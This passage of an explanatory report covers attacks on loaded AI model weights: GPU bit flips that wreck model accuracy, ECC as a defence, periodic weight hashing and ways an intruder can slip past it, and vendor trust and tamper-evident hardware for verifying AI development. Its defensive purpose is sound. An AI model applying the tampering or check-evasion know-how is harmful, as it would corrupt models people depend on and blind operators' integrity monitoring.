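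| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, with the flip landing on a different weight each time. An attacker would need fewer, since eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99 percent of a model's accuracy.

One bit can do this much damage because FP16, the number format in these tests, stores a number's digits separately from its exponent, which sets its size. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips hit this bit. The other two changed bits in the digits and had almost no effect.

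In bfloat16, the same position in the two bytes also holds the top bit of the exponent, and changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128. So one flip could probably ruin the 70-billion-parameter model too, although Lin and colleagues did not test language models. The operator would notice if the model started producing nonsense. Adding a backdoor is harder than ruining the model and would probably take several flips in chosen places.

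The attack has demanding conditions. The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with the GPU's error correction off. The two have to take turns using the GPU without its memory being cleared between turns. The demonstration also relied on a memory manager that gives memory released by one user straight to the next.

Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100 data-centre GPU or an RTX 3080 laptop GPU, and could not determine why. The A100's memory has built-in error correction, which might have hidden some flips. The H100, the B100 and the RTX 5090 also have built-in error correction, and Lin and colleagues think this makes the attack harder but not impossible. NVIDIA's confidential mode also gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine, so an attacker can't share it as the attacker did in the demonstration. The hospital's server, with H100s in confidential mode, would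 have both protections.

NVIDIA confirmed the problem on the A6000 and was still investigating a fix when the paper appeared.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits with the data. In a small seven-bit version, positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits and the other four hold data. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even.

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
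|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail while check 1 passes. The failed checks add up to 6, so the memory flips bit 6 back. An eighth bit covering all the others lets the memory detect two flips, but not repair them. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, and the memory then changes a bit that was right.

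On the A6000, ECC corrects single-bit flips and would have stopped the attack. Lin and colleagues found that it slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. It also takes up about 6.5 percent of the memory. Three A6000s have 144 GB, barely enough for the 140 GB of weights. Turning on ECC would leave about 135 GB, so the operator would need a fourth card. For most operators the expense is probably worth it, because ECC also repairs random faults.

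ECC does not protect against an intruder who can write to GPU memory in the normal way, because each write updates the check bits to match the new data, just as a hub displays a new checksum for an altered upload.

### Hashing the weights again

The operator can detect changes in memory by periodically hashing the loaded weights and comparing the result with the original digest. The loading program in the TEE can do this and put the new digest in a fresh report. The hospital has to check that the program rehashes the weights. Duddu and He's answer records, for example, reuse the digest from startup, so they would not show a bit that flipped an hour later.

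The hash has to cover the copy in GPU memory, because the files on disk would still match even if that copy had been altered. It also has to cover every weight, since a spot check would probably miss one flipped bit in 140 GB. Duddu and He's results suggest an estimate of roughly nine minutes per pass, so an hourly check would occupy a processor core for 15 percent of the time. Hashing on the GPU, as in *Sentry*, should be faster but would use GPU time needed for answering customers.

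A flipped bit normally stays flipped until the server reloads the weights, so the next full hash will detect it. If the program keeps a Merkle tree, it can also identify the altered block. Comparing that block with the original may suggest the cause. A single wrong bit looks like a fault or a Rowhammer attack, while a whole row of new values looks like a deliberate edit.

Periodic hashing can miss a change that someone reverses before the next check. If the server hashes the weights every hour and an intruder swaps in altered ones for five minutes at a random moment, the chance of catching the swap is about 1 in 12. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid the checks, so the operator should vary the times. Even when a check finds a change, customers may already have received up to an hour of answers from the altered weights. An intruder who controls the hashing program can make it report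 the old digest indefinitely.

### The vendor and the people with access

The hospital has to trust the chip maker's keys. Intel signs the certificates that identify genuine processors, so anyone who could misuse its signing key could certify their own key and make reports from an ordinary computer pass as genuine. The hospital can also do little to check the hardware's design. Shen and Qin point out that AMD does not publish how it protects the root seed, and they had to reverse-engineer the chip to find the weakness.

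Anyone relying on attestation also has to trust the processor's update process. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw it had found in AMD's processors, which used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. AMD released updates with higher version numbers, so customers could tell from an attestation report whether a machine had the fix. They still had to trust AMD to write the fix correctly and sign only genuine updates.

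Finally, the hospital has to trust whoever can open the server. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider the hardest case, in which governments want to verify each other's AI development and the government being checked owns all the machines. They propose sealing AI chips in secure enclosures and using open designs that outsiders can audit. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector whether someone has opened it, which they consider enough for checking past use. To guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure would also have to permanently disable the chip if someone broke in.

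The proposed hardware does not yet exist at scale. Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer starts work, chips with built-in protection would take roughly 4 to 8 years to replace unprotected ones in frontier AI development. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find them easier to remove.
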